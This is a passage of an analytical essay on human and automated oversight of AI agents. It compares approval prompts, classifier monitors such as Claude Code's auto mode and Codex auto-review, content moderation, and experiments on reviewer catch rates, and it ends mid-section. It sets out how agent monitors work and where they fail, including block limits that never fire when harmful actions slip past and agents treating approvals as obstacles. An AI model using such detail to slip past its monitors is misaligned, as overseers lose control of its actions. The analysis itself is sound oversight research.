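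Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they have not shown it happening. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make careful review even less likely.

The evidence for the wider argument is uneven. Decades of research on automation support the claim that people lose skills and awareness when they only monitor. For agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely heavily on developers' own accounts of losing focus. They also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that is a very different task from supervising an agent. Critics might say that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns documents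 for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while its plan unfolds. This difference makes adaptation harder but doesn't rule it out.

They propose a long list of remedies, and recommend combining several:

- **Deliberate friction:** reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind.
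- **Rotation and breaks:** reviewers move between tasks, and between assisted and unassisted work, before their attention fades.
- **Practice:** reviewers regularly do the underlying job without AI, so that they can still recognise good work.
- **Planted errors:** the organisation inserts known mistakes and sees whether reviewers catch them.

Planted errors seem particularly worthwhile where real harm is rare. At the imaginary service with 10 million actions a day, a reviewer who checks 400 random actions a day would encounter a harmful one about once every 25 working days, so it could take years to discover that the reviewer misses half of them. Planting two errors a day would test the reviewer 50 times in that period and use only 2 of the 400 daily checks.

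Other remedies take much more of reviewers' time. If recording a judgement first adds 30 seconds to a 72-second check, and reviewers spend one working day in ten on unaided practice, the service's 500 reviewers can check about 127,000 actions a day instead of 200,000. Each check may be better, but the service would be even less able to keep up with its traffic. Mitchell and colleagues address part of this problem by setting in advance what an agent may do without approval, which saves people's attention for decisions that need it. They also acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to curb their over-reliance.

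### Whether better oversight is the right goal

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green doubts that improving the overseer's position is the right place to start. He compared 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms with research on how people use such tools, and found little reason to think that people could do what the policies expected. He also found that the policies can legitimise flawed systems, because the promise of a human check makes a controversial algorithm look acceptable and lets agencies and suppliers shift blame to front-line staff.

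Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a say through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the system. In Poland, the employment service would have had to defend sorting job seekers into three categories, and show in trials that advisers correct wrong classifications, before it classified anybody. Passi and Singh would have kept the advisers and given them more time, better information and real authority.

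These positions differ mainly over what should happen before anyone knows whether advisers reliably catch the algorithm's mistakes. If trials showed that they did, Green's objection to the oversight would be much weaker, though the agency would still have to justify the sorting itself. Until then, Green would make the agency wait, which seems right for welfare and policing, where the people affected can't choose a different agency. The proposal is harder to apply to a private company's shopping agent, since it's unclear who would vote on it, and prior approval can't catch a problem that appears only in use.

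David Manheim and Aidan Homewood argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) that people use the word "oversight" too broadly. They use "control" for operational measures that aim to prevent failures before or while a system runs. They reserve "oversight" for setting policy, or for reviewing events afterwards to detect failures, repair the damage and create incentives to do better. Anthropic's late discovery of the Philadelphia tip was oversight in this sense, whereas a technical block on submitting forms would have been control.

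The distinction shows that some promises of supervision are empty. A company that reviews an agent's irreversible payments only after they are made can discover mistaken payments but can't stop them. Manheim and Homewood want organisations to document which kind of supervision they have and where neither is enough. Under their proposal, the Polish service would have had to state who could correct a job seeker's category before that person lost support and, separately, who would look for patterns of error later.

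Passi and Singh draw on *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), in which the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish examines blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the pilots of Air France Flight 447, who had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009.

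In real cases, fault is often shared. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver could have been watching the road, which was the job. But US safety investigators also faulted Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive during hours of monitoring that rarely required them to act.

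Elish diagnoses the problem more than she prescribes a remedy, but her diagnosis implies that those with the power to prevent harm should be liable for it. One click on an approval prompt should not transfer responsibility from a company to a user who had no realistic way to judge the action. In Poland, a manager who forbade overrides, not the adviser who obeyed, should have answered for a wrong category.

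### Answering for outcomes without watching every action

Much of this debate concerns people who review actions one by one, and growing traffic will overwhelm them however well an organisation treats them. Answering for outcomes doesn't always require reviewing every action. An appeals office, for example, looks only at decisions that somebody contests. Suppose people contest 1 in 1,000 of the imaginary service's 10 million daily actions, and a proper review of each appeal takes 20 minutes. The 500 reviewers could hear 12,000 appeals a day, enough for the 10,000 that arrive. At 100 million actions a day, the service would need about 4,200 reviewers to hear 100,000 appeals. Appeals need far fewer staff than universal review, but the number still rises with traffic. They also miss harm that victims never notice or don't have the energy to contest.

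Liability works better at high volume. A court or regulator can hold an operator responsible for a whole pattern of harm in one case, and that prospect gives the operator a reason to prevent further harm by whatever means work, including enforced limits and automated monitors. But someone has to detect the harm and trace it to the operator. The Philadelphia police received an anonymous tip and had nobody to hold accountable for it until Anthropic came forward.

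## The case for automated monitors

An operator that has to pay for harm needs a way to find it, and at high volume people can't do most of the checking. Supporters of automated monitors therefore want to use software to monitor other software. They agree that many questions about conduct need judgment, so they doubt that signatures and fixed limits are enough, but they don't think a person has to make every judgment.

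A monitor doesn't tire, and it can check every action before it takes effect. It can also deal with questions that a signature can't settle. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated lines of work on a piece of software. The agent issued a command to delete branches on a remote server. A signature could have shown that the agent was using the user's account, but not whether the user meant those copies or only the ones on their own machine. Anthropic designed its monitor to block such a deletion because the request is vague and the damage is irreversible.

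### Why Meta and Anthropic turned to monitors

Meta (2026) announced in March that AI systems would do more of the enforcement of its social media rules and that it would rely less on outside firms for reviewers. The new tools use large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Part of Meta's argument, made in *How technology detects violations*, is that even thousands of reviewers cannot check everything. Meta also thinks software is better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content and to areas such as scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics. The new systems cover languages spoken by 98 percent of people online.

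In one of Meta's examples, someone logged in to a stolen account from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. Each action looked harmless on its own, but the system identified the combination as a threat. A person who saw all three together might have done the same, so part of the system's advantage comes from gathering the evidence rather than judging it better.

Anthropic's reasons have more to do with attention. Claude Code used to ask for approval before most commands and file changes. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) explains why the company began replacing most of these prompts with a monitor in August. Developers had to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. They approved nearly all the requests, and Anthropic suspects that many did so by reflex. Others had already avoided the prompts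 by writing very permissive rules or turning the checks off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

On this view, a monitor can only be compared fairly with a distracted user or with no check at all. Both companies also benefit when their agents work longer without interruption, so they had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

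Emre Kazim, whose company Holistic AI sells tools for governing AI, wants to apply the approach much more widely. In SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026), he proposes that people set the rules and thresholds, design the escalation routes and answer for failures, while independent AI systems do the monitoring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more cautious. It accepts that people can't approve every step of a long task, but recommends human decisions at set points, depending on how risky and reversible an action is, and includes AI-assisted oversight as one option among several.

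### How a monitor sorts actions

Most monitors apply fixed rules first, because these need little computing power and are predictable. A merchant using Radar, the fraud monitor of the payments company Stripe, can block every card issued abroad or send any prepaid-card payment above $1,000 for review. Social media companies also look for copies of posts they have already banned.

Rules like these handle small but important differences poorly. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives the example of an image with a false health headline, a screenshot of the same image with a menu bar at the top, and a near-copy in which two changed words make the headline true. An exact hash would miss the screenshot, while a looser match might also remove the corrected version.

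Actions the rules don't settle go to a *classifier*, a model that estimates how likely each one is to be harmful. Developers usually train it on examples people have labelled, or give a language model written criteria. TSPA, the professional association for people who enforce platforms' rules, describes a typical classifier for hate speech that gives each post a score between 0 and 1. The operator then chooses thresholds. It might remove posts that score above 0.99, send those between 0.8 and 0.99 to a reviewer, and leave the rest alone. Radar scores payments from 0 to 99. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, the default threshold is 65 for elevated risk and 75 for high risk, and Radar normally blocks high-risk payments.

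Claude Code follows a similar order, which Anthropic's *Permission modes* sets out with a number of exceptions:

1. The user's own rules allow some actions, forbid others and require an approval prompt for others. Claude Code sets aside any permission broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes.
2. The agent can read files and edit those in its working folder without further review.
3. A classifier, by default another Claude model, reviews everything else, including most commands and network requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't influence the verdict.
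4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to continue.

In the design Anthropic first described, the classifier answers yes or no instead of giving a score, so how readily it blocks an action depends on the wording of its instructions rather than a numerical threshold. The instruction for the quick first pass is to "err on the side of blocking". If that pass flags an action, a slower second pass reasons through the same material and either confirms or lifts the block.

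Claude Code also pauses the monitor and brings back approval prompts after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Automatic review resumes once the user approves the blocked action. If each check had an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of three given checks in a row all being false alarms would be one in a million. Three consecutive blocks therefore probably have a common cause. Anthropic considers the usual explanation to be that the classifier lacks some fact about the user's systems, but the agent may also keep attempting something it shouldn't. A person can often tell which it is, so this is a sensible point to involve one.

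At the same false-alarm rate, however, a session would reach the limit of twenty by chance after about 2,000 checks. Neither limit helps when the classifier misses harmful actions. If it allows all of them, the block count stays at zero and the prompts never return.

The fallback also works only when a person is present. Anthropic originally ended unattended runs when they reached a limit, but the current version drops the blocked action and lets the agent continue. Codex is stricter and, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, interrupts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

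*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) objects that monitoring finds problems without preventing them. That is true of software that reads logs afterwards, but not of a monitor that can block an action before it happens. The paper's other objection, that monitoring agents are exposed to the same risks as the agents they monitor, is harder to answer. Trębacz and colleagues point out that an agent trained to finish tasks may treat an approval requirement as an obstacle, whereas a separate reviewer only has to decide whether the action should go ahead. Using a separate reviewer removes this conflict of aims, but two models from the same developer may still miss the same problems.

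### Choosing a threshold

At the imaginary service with 10 million actions a day, the monitor caught 95 percent of the 1,000 harmful actions and falsely flagged 1 percent of the rest. Suppose the operator raises the score an action needs before the monitor flags it. The monitor then catches 80 percent of harmful actions and falsely flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones.

| | First threshold | Stricter threshold |
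|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged | 950 | 800 |
| Harmful actions missed | 50 | 200 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 99,990 | 9,999 |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 1 percent | about 7 percent |
| Share of review capacity needed | about 50 percent | about 5 percent |

The stricter threshold misses 150 more harmful actions but flags 89,991 fewer harmless ones, or about 600 fewer false alarms for each extra miss. If one miss does as much damage as 600 false alarms, the two settings are equally good, leaving aside the cost of review. An operator might prefer the stricter threshold for spam, where a miss is a nuisance, and the looser one for transfers that could empty a customer's savings.

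Review capacity can change which threshold prevents more harm. At 100 million actions a day, the first threshold produces more flags than the 500 reviewers can check, so they find only about 1,880 of the 10,000 harmful actions. The stricter threshold produces 107,990 flags, which they can check in little more than half their time. If they recognise every harmful action they see, they stop 8,000. A monitor that flags fewer harmful actions can therefore help reviewers stop more than four times as many, because they have time to check all its flags.

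The stricter threshold would still be a poor basis for automatic blocking, since it would stop more than 12 harmless actions for every harmful one. The operator could use it to choose which actions reviewers see, and block actions automatically only at much higher scores.

Too many false alarms also tempt people to bypass the monitor. For this reason, when OpenAI built an AI system to review programmers' code, it accepted that the system would catch somewhat fewer errors in return for fewer false alarms.

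### Who pays for each kind of error

Weighing one miss against 600 false alarms is simplest when the same party bears the cost of both. Merchants come fairly close. Stripe holds them ultimately responsible for the payments they accept, so a miss can cost a merchant the money, while a false alarm loses it a sale and inconveniences an honest customer. Stripe's *Radar risk settings* lets merchants, but not the customers whose cards fail, choose "Maximize protection", "Balance risk and revenue" or "Maximize revenue", and then adjusts the blocking threshold automatically.

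If a monitor wrongly blocks an action by Claude Code, the agent can usually try another approach. A harmful action that the monitor misses could destroy the user's work or damage systems that colleagues share. This is a reason to make the monitor cautious, at least until it blocks actions so often that people switch it off.

On social media, most of the harm from a monitor's errors falls on people who have no control over its threshold. They include victims of scams that the monitor misses and users who lose posts or accounts to false alarms. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, reports that Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes on 17 October 2026, at the height of a national day of action. Administrators could not use the account for several hours more, so the organisers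 lost the afternoon even though the account was restored. Meta first blamed unusually high activity, then said its security systems had detected a Claude-based tool reading profiles and posts.

A court can shift more of the burden onto the platform. In the same month, the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained that Meta was restricting its reach, which Meta attributed to technical errors. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court ordered Meta to treat both presidential candidates equally or face a fine of 500,000 reais a day, about $98,000. Meta then listed measures that included human review, within two hours, of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts, a service few ordinary users could obtain.

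Most of them depend on appeals. Meta promises in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that people will make the final decision when someone appeals against a disabled account. But Constantin reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (2026) that users who lost accounts by mistake could often appeal only to more AI. TSPA warns that automating appeals and quality checks makes serious problems more likely to go unnoticed, since that is where people would otherwise find the monitor's mistakes.

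Those mistakes can also affect many people at once. In March 2021, a bug in Twitter's automated enforcement suspended users for up to 12 hours for posting the word "Memphis". Tired reviewers make mistakes too, but hundreds of them are unlikely to make the same one on the same day.

### How a monitor's judgment differs from verification

Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can verify a digital signature and get the same answer. A monitor estimates whether an action is harmful. A score of 0.9 is a 90 percent probability only if about nine in ten actions with that score turn out to be harmful. Someone has to check this by comparing scores with known outcomes, and the relationship can change as users and offenders change their behaviour.

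Outsiders usually can't repeat the judgment either. Platforms keep the details of their models secret so that offenders can't exploit them, as TSPA explains, and even the owners of a complex model may not be able to tell clearly why it reached a decision. Stripe changes the reported score on a small share of payments to measure how well its models perform. This is a reasonable way to test a fraud monitor, but it means merchants can't assume that every reported score is the model's actual estimate.

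Codex is more open, because OpenAI publishes the policy its reviewing agent applies. Outsiders can read and dispute the rules, but applying them still takes a language model's judgment. Trębacz and colleagues write that their monitor "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", meaning it can consider context and intent but can't guarantee the same protection as a fixed barrier. They don't expect such monitors to offer that guarantee in future.

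A company could sign a record of every verdict. Others could then verify that the monitor gave a certain post a score of 0.97 and that nobody altered the record later, but not that the post was hate speech. Outsiders could learn more by running the monitor on many cases with known answers and counting its errors. This would test a claim about the monitor's average performance without proving any single verdict right, and it would require access that platforms seldom give. Wallace cites an October 2026 report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, which found that platforms had disclosed little about how their automated systems work or how they test them.

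## How much can people review, and how well?

In the example of a service with 10 million actions a day, we have so far assumed that the 500 reviewers recognise every harmful action they see. Researchers were testing how well people supervise machines long before automated agents existed, and their results give little support to that assumption.

### Control rooms and cockpits

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses industrial plants, cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect rare faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they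 are.

Companies install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator can't check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". That is too strong for many approval prompts, since a competent programmer who reads a command to delete a folder can usually tell what it will do. The half-hour limit on attention is more worrying for people who approve commands all day.

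In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that tested how well people catch an automated aid's mistakes. Eighty students used a basic flight simulator, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, distinguishes omission errors, where people overlook a problem because the aid did not announce it, from commission errors, where they follow the aid although other evidence contradicts it.

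The aid stayed silent on six events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of the six on average, or 41 percent, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3 percent. On six other events the aid gave wrong instructions, and the students followed 3.92 of them on average. They didn't trust the aid blindly and even underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81 percent of events when it actually announced 94 percent.

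Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) said the gap "should set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. The aid gained them about 11 correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and lost them about 6 on the 12 where it failed. It was therefore worth having unless errors made when the aid fails do nearly twice as much damage as other errors, which they might in a real cockpit.

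### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic published a much larger test in August 2026, when it announced that a monitor would replace most approval prompts in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one approval prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, then recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

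The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The monitor blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reported how often each caught something the other missed, and the remaining figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

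If either the tester or the monitor could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands (89.6 percent), compared with 937 (89.0 percent) for the monitor alone. The testers therefore caught 6 of the 116 commands the monitor missed. They would have caught about 16 if they had spotted these as often as they spotted dangerous commands in general. The commands the monitor missed were probably harder for people too, which is a problem for any system that relies on people and monitors to catch each other's misses.

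The result also depends on who makes the final decision. Suppose the monitor only refers suspicious commands to a person, who can let them through. If people checked referred commands no more carefully than the testers did, only 137 would stop. A warning would probably make people check more carefully, but the experiment didn't test that.

Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than the same people as they tired.

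Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a bad approval did them no harm, and people might read more carefully when their own files are at risk. But the testers knew they were being evaluated and the command was blatant, which should have made the test easier. The figure of 13.6 percent may not hold elsewhere, but these weaknesses would have to be very large to explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

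### What a high approval rate shows

Users approve 97 percent of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic. That figure alone doesn't show that they click by reflex, since even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99 percent if 1 action in 10,000 were harmful. An approval rate is weak evidence of how many harmful actions reviewers catch unless we also know how many requests they should have refused.

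The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are able to push back. But people reject plans for many reasons, such as preferring another way to do the job. A high rejection rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in a plan they otherwise liked.

People's efforts to avoid the prompts are stronger evidence of fatigue. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Developers who take these approvals as a sign of growing trust may be wrong.

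*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt did not give enough information, and a few cases involved both. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever code the script contains. Reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't help, because it leaves out what the user needs to know.

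People can approve fewer actions individually without reducing their oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic's usage data, which suggest that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. These users may be saving their attention for moments when something looks wrong, but they would then miss problems that look normal.

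### Finished work that looks right

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who could program in Python six short tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, a visible defect made the supplied checks fail, and a comment explained why. In the other two, the code passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke a requirement. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

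Participants had to get a passing result before handing in their work, so the visible defects were hard to overlook. They found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them did try to check. In one task the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues followed all 71 cases through the stages of checking:

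- In 65 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required tests.
- In 40, they looked into a risk connected with the task's requirements.
- In 35, they produced evidence that exposed the defect.
- In 30, they understood what the evidence meant.
- In 26, they then fixed the defect. They fixed two more by other routes.

The most common failure was checking something, but nothing relevant to the defect. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the silent defects, while beginners fixed 17 percent. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. An operator who wants better review of this kind has to pay for more skilled reviewers and more of their time.

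A recent failure may also make people more attentive, though only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people.

Experienced developers take shortcuts in reviewing agents' work that would miss silent defects. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 such developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran. Many judged its work by whether its plan had looked sensible, whether the tests passed and whether anything stood out when they skimmed the result. Some trusted the agent when the work was unfamiliar to them. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known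 a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, since nobody could keep up by reading everything. Before the agent started, the developers also put a lot of their effort into listing forbidden actions, agreeing on a plan and splitting large jobs into small pieces they could test separately. Interviews can't measure how many errors these practices caught.

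### From catch rates to harm stopped

At the imaginary service, the monitor flags 950 harmful actions a day, along with 99,990 harmless ones. If the reviewers recognise harmful actions as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, they stop 129 and release the other 821. If they recognise 90 percent, they stop 855, which is 726 more a day. Moving the monitor from its first threshold to the stricter one meant it flagged 150 fewer harmful actions, so the quality of review can matter more than the setting of the monitor.

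Each reviewer receives about 200 flagged actions a day, about two of which are harmful. A reviewer who spends 72 seconds on each action reaches the fiftieth after an hour. Testers' catch rate fell to 5 percent late in their sessions. If the reviewers' rate then fell to the same level and stayed there all day, the whole team would stop about 48 harmful actions.

Professional reviewers may do better than these low figures, because their job is to look for harm, while a programmer who gets an approval prompt is trying to finish something else. But 90 percent is only an illustration, and people did not do that well in any of the experiments on agents described here.

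### Reports that nobody at the receiving end asked for

Automation also creates review work for people who have never used an agent. A small team maintains curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and runs on a vast number of devices. In 2019 the project began offering a *bug bounty*, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. The share of reports that described a real flaw had been above 15 percent, but it fell below 5 percent in 2025 as people submitted plausible reports written with AI. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended the payments at the end of January 2026.

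When 15 percent of the reports identified real flaws, the team had to investigate about seven reports to find one. At 5 percent, it had to investigate 20, about three times as many. The people who sent the reports did almost none of this work.

In the months that followed, Stenberg said that the junk reports had largely stopped. The team then faced a growing number of good reports, nearly all prepared by people using AI, which put it under heavy load. Ending the payments may have discouraged careless senders, but AI tools also became much better at finding flaws over the same period, so the case doesn't show which change mattered more. Filtering is less able to reduce the new load, because someone has to repair the real flaws that these reports describe.

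### Fewer, larger and better-presented decisions

Defenders of human review can reply that most of these failures come from how operators ask for it. People click through hundreds of trivial prompts, but they might review well if operators asked less often, about something larger, and showed them what was at stake. The 39 percent rejection rate for plans gives this argument some initial support, and experiments have since tested parts of it.

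Better presentation has the strongest results. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send it to the auditor. A plain prompt shows an approved recipient and an ordinary file name, so the request looks fine.

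With plain prompts, participants approved 55.0 percent of the unsafe requests. With the user's original restriction and a full log of the agent's steps, they approved 32.5 percent. The best display added a single statement connecting the steps, for example that the attachment contained material from the raw rows, and participants who used it approved 24.2 percent. Most of the improvement came from showing the restriction and the log. The further drop with the best display could be due to chance.

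Decisions took a median of 33 seconds instead of 16, and participants with the best display refused 14 percent of the harmless requests. If reviewers at the imaginary service did the same, they would stop about 720 of the 950 harmful actions but also refuse about 14,000 harmless ones. That may still be a good tradeoff for irreversible actions.

A clearer display can also mislead. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using a web-browsing agent. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent couldn't find a youth price, so it estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed but still didn't get the right answer.

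For the last study, the researchers built a display that checked off the task's requirements, listed the agent's assumptions and linked both to evidence. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the old one. Judging by the published averages, they spotted 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. They found errors faster with the new display, but when they accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

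The ticks may explain part of this, because they appeared whenever the agent reported meeting a requirement, even if the report was wrong. Hossain and colleagues designed their display to draw on a separate record of the agent's actions, and the statements their participants saw were correct. Presentation seems to help most when it includes evidence from a source other than the agent, though two small studies with different tasks can't establish that.

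In the one direct test, asking people for approval less often did not help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group reviewed each action separately. Another first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This approach resembles Mitchell and colleagues' proposal to settle in advance what an agent may do without approval.

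The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But people with rules blocked only 97 of 245 unrequested actions, about 40 percent, while people who reviewed each action blocked 59.6 percent. The rules group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40 percent in the other group. Setting the rules may have made them feel that they had already made the important decisions, though Yan didn't test that explanation. Yan also recruited some of the rules group after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison less reliable.

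Despite these results, fewer prompts may be safer when reviewers get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that a system that refers 500 actions a day to the reviewer can be less safe than one that refers five. No people took part, so the result depends on how the model represents fatigue. Yan's participants had only 18 actions to deal with in about 11 minutes, so they had little time to tire. Reducing prompts might help more over a working day.

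Reviewing an agent's larger decisions, such as its plan, can't catch mistakes it has not yet made. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to find the earliest fault in each of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 37 runs, the fault arose while the agents were setting up the task or deciding what to do. In the other 58, it arose later, mostly as they carried out steps or interpreted results. Even a perfect review of the initial plan would therefore have missed most of the faults. A check partway through could catch more, but half the faults had occurred by 18 percent of the way through a run, so the check would need to come early and leave time for repairs.

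### An experiment that would settle it

The catch rates in these studies vary widely, and so does the frequency of the problems that people had to find.

| Study | What people had to catch | How common it was | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A clearly dangerous command | 1 per session | 13.6 percent |
| Skitka | Events that the aid did not announce | 6 of 100 events | 59 percent |
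| Dissanayake and colleagues | Silent defects in code | 2 of 6 tasks | 39 percent |
| Yan, approving each action | Actions the user had not requested | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6 percent |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, either display | Wrong answers | Half of answers | 54 percent |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | Unsafe requests | Half of requests | 45 percent |
| Hossain and colleagues, best display | Unsafe requests | Half of requests | 76 percent |

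The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, and the pattern isn't neat. But by far the lowest rate comes from the only test in which people might approve dozens of harmless requests before seeing one dangerous command. The best result comes from a test in which every second request was unsafe, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. Nobody yet knows how much a better display would help when harm is rare, and Hossain and colleagues call for studies that vary how often violations occur.

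A decisive experiment would vary both how actions are grouped for approval and how often they are harmful. Researchers would randomly assign reviewers to approve actions either one by one or in larger groups with the consequences explained. Under each method, half the actions would be harmful for some reviewers and one in 1,000 for others. Reviewers would work on their own projects for several weeks, and the harmful actions would look real but do nothing. The researchers would count the harmful actions stopped, the harmless ones refused and the total time spent. They would also run a monitor on the same actions, without showing reviewers its results, to count the harmful actions that people caught and it missed.

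A large company could run such a trial. If reviewers performed similarly, about 100 harmful actions per group would usually be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 13.6 percent from one of 30 percent. If 1 in 1,000 actions were harmful, each group would need to review 100,000 actions, which 25 people each checking 400 a day could do in two working weeks. Reviewers differ, so a real trial would need more of them. Bainbridge also warns that artificially raising a system's failure rate makes operators distrust it. The trial would have to address this, perhaps by waiting until the end to tell reviewers which actions were planted.

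If reviewers shown grouped, well-presented decisions still caught most harmful actions when only 1 in 1,000 actions was harmful, the defenders of human review would be largely right, and operators could fix much of the problem by redesigning their prompts. If the catch rate fell towards 13.6 percent however the decisions were displayed, the obstacle would be the rarity of harmful actions, and operators would do better to have people set limits, hear appeals and investigate failures than approve actions one by one.

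## How reliable are automated monitors?

Social media platforms have run automated monitors for years, and EU law makes the largest ones publish figures on how often their software is right. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU between July and December 2025, according to Social Media Today, and software acted without human review in 93.8 percent of cases. TikTok said that 97.6 percent of its automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". This figure measures how many of its decisions were right, so it can't be compared directly with the much lower results of the experiments on human reviewers, which measured how much harm people caught.

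### What TikTok's 97.6 percent means

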